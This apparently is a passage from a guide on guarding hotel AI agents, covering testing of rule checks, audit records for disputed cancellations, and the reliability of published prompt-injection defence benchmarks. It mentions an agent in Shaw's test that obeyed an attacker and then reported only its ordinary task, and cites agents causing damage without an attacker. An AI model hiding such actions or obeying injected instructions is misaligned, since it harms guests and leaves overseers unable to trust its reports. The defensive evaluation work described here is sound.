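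*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports tests of 16 airline rules before live use. The rules gave the expected answer in 32 of 33 handwritten cases, and they refused none of the 49 correct changes in the test's answer key when the researchers replayed these in order. During live use, the rules refused one change that matched the key because the agent had asked for new flights before upgrading the ticket. The refusal was right, since the policy required the upgrade first, but the replay would never have included this case because it made the changes in the correct order.

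For the invented hotels, the tests could include these:

- The agent tries to refund €199, €200 and minus €50. The check should allow only the €199 refund.
- The PMS fails to return the payer. The check should refuse the refund.
- Two clerks ask for a €180 refund on the same stay at the same moment. The check should allow only one.
- A name search finds two guests. The program should ask which one the clerk means.
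- The pricing assistant sets a room at €18 through its own connector. The PMS should reject the price.

Somebody also has to confirm that the tests ran. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) used ToolGuard, but a faulty line in the generated tests stopped them from working, and ToolGuard fell back to producing seven guards that had not passed any tests. After the researchers corrected the line, all 56 tests passed, so the guards were sound, but nobody could have known that until the tests ran.

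The owner can then enforce the rules one tool at a time, starting with the tools that had no wrong refusals in the trial. Each later rule change should go through the same tests and a short period in log-only mode.

### What to keep for a disputed booking

Suppose a guest complains in March that the hotel cancelled an October booking and kept €180. The guest says they only asked about the cancellation fee. The property management system shows that the hotel's AI agent cancelled the booking, but not whether the guest asked it to. To answer the complaint, the hotel needs a record that links the guest's message to the cancellation.

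| Question | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Who made the request? | The original message, its time, and how the hotel verified the sender |
| What did the guest agree to? | The exact fee and terms on the guest's screen, and the answer |
| What did the agent propose? | The complete tool call, and the versions of the agent and model |
| Why did the check allow it? | The facts it used and their sources, the version of the policy, and any approval by staff |
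| What happened to the booking? | The record before and after, the PMS's response, and the request key that links any retries |

AAIF recommends linking the information the agent received, the action it requested, the policy that allowed it and the result. AWS logs the decisions of its own check, but such a log would not normally include the screen where the guest agreed to the fee. The hotel has to save that screen separately, under the same reference number.

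The agent's own account of the conversation is not a sufficient record. In Shaw's test, the one agent that followed an attacker's instructions reported only that it had completed its ordinary task. The program should therefore record events as they happen, and the agent should not have permission to edit that record.

AAIF advises leaving secrets out of the record. For a hotel, these would include tokens and verification codes, and the hotel should leave out card numbers too. The hotel also needs to decide when to delete old records. If it deletes them after 30 days, it will have nothing to show the guest in March, but if it keeps every conversation forever, it creates a large store of personal data that someone could steal.

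### How far to trust the test results

Most results for individual systems come from the people who built them, who also chose the tasks, wrote the rules and adapted the rival systems for comparison. Their results can still be right, but independent tests are more useful, and a few appeared in 2026.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences using the original code or trained models. Its tasks are longer than those in earlier benchmarks, and agents have to change their plans as they go. When not under attack, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks with no defence, 7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. Progent's own researchers had found almost no drop in task completion on AgentDojo, where the tasks are simpler.

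Li and colleagues had built two of the ten defences, so they were not entirely neutral. One of the two, DRIFT, completed 30% of the tasks, more than Progent or CaMeL, and the other completed only 10%. The researchers also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which a hotel would not do. Still, the drop is too large to assume that a system will work as well on a hotel's tasks as it did in its builders' tests.

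Another comparison is more favorable to Progent. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the released versions of Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59, and CaMeL completed 29. Like the earlier comparison, this one was run by researchers who built a competing system, in this case SecureClaw.

Few of the tests involve attackers who adapt to the defence. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that tests with fixed attacks have misled researchers before. They cite a study of 12 earlier defences, which mostly tried to detect hostile text or train models to ignore it. Most of these defences were reported to stop almost all attacks, but once the attackers adapted, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of them.

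Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent with a small open model. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% when the researchers tailored the attack to it. These results are encouraging, but the researchers tried only one tailored attack, and it may have been weak. Under attack, the agent with Progent completed 27% of its tasks instead of 45%, and it needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is developing security tools of the same general kind.

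Attacks can also fail because the agent is able to do very little. In a second *LEANGUARD* test, the rules reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents were allowed only to read data, and their success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. *LEANGUARD* acknowledges that the result overstates the protection a business would get if its agents could also make changes.

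Some published figures may be wrong. Shaw examined an existing benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 attacks never reached the agent. The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent used it for the user's own task. When Shaw scored the same runs by what the agent did with the tool, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. This is a small study by one researcher, but a hotel could easily make the same scoring error by counting every refund during an attack as a theft.

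There seems to be no published study of these controls in use at a hotel or by a landlord. The closest tests use a fictional airline, with a language model playing the customer. They don't include tired night auditors, guests who share a name, or a second connector the owner doesn't know about, so their error rates may not apply to a real front desk.

Counts of real incidents don't fill this gap, because they give no failure rate unless the number of agents running is also known. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells products that control agents. The list is more useful for finding cases that involve bookings or payments, which an investigator could then check against statements from the companies concerned, as is possible for PocketOS.
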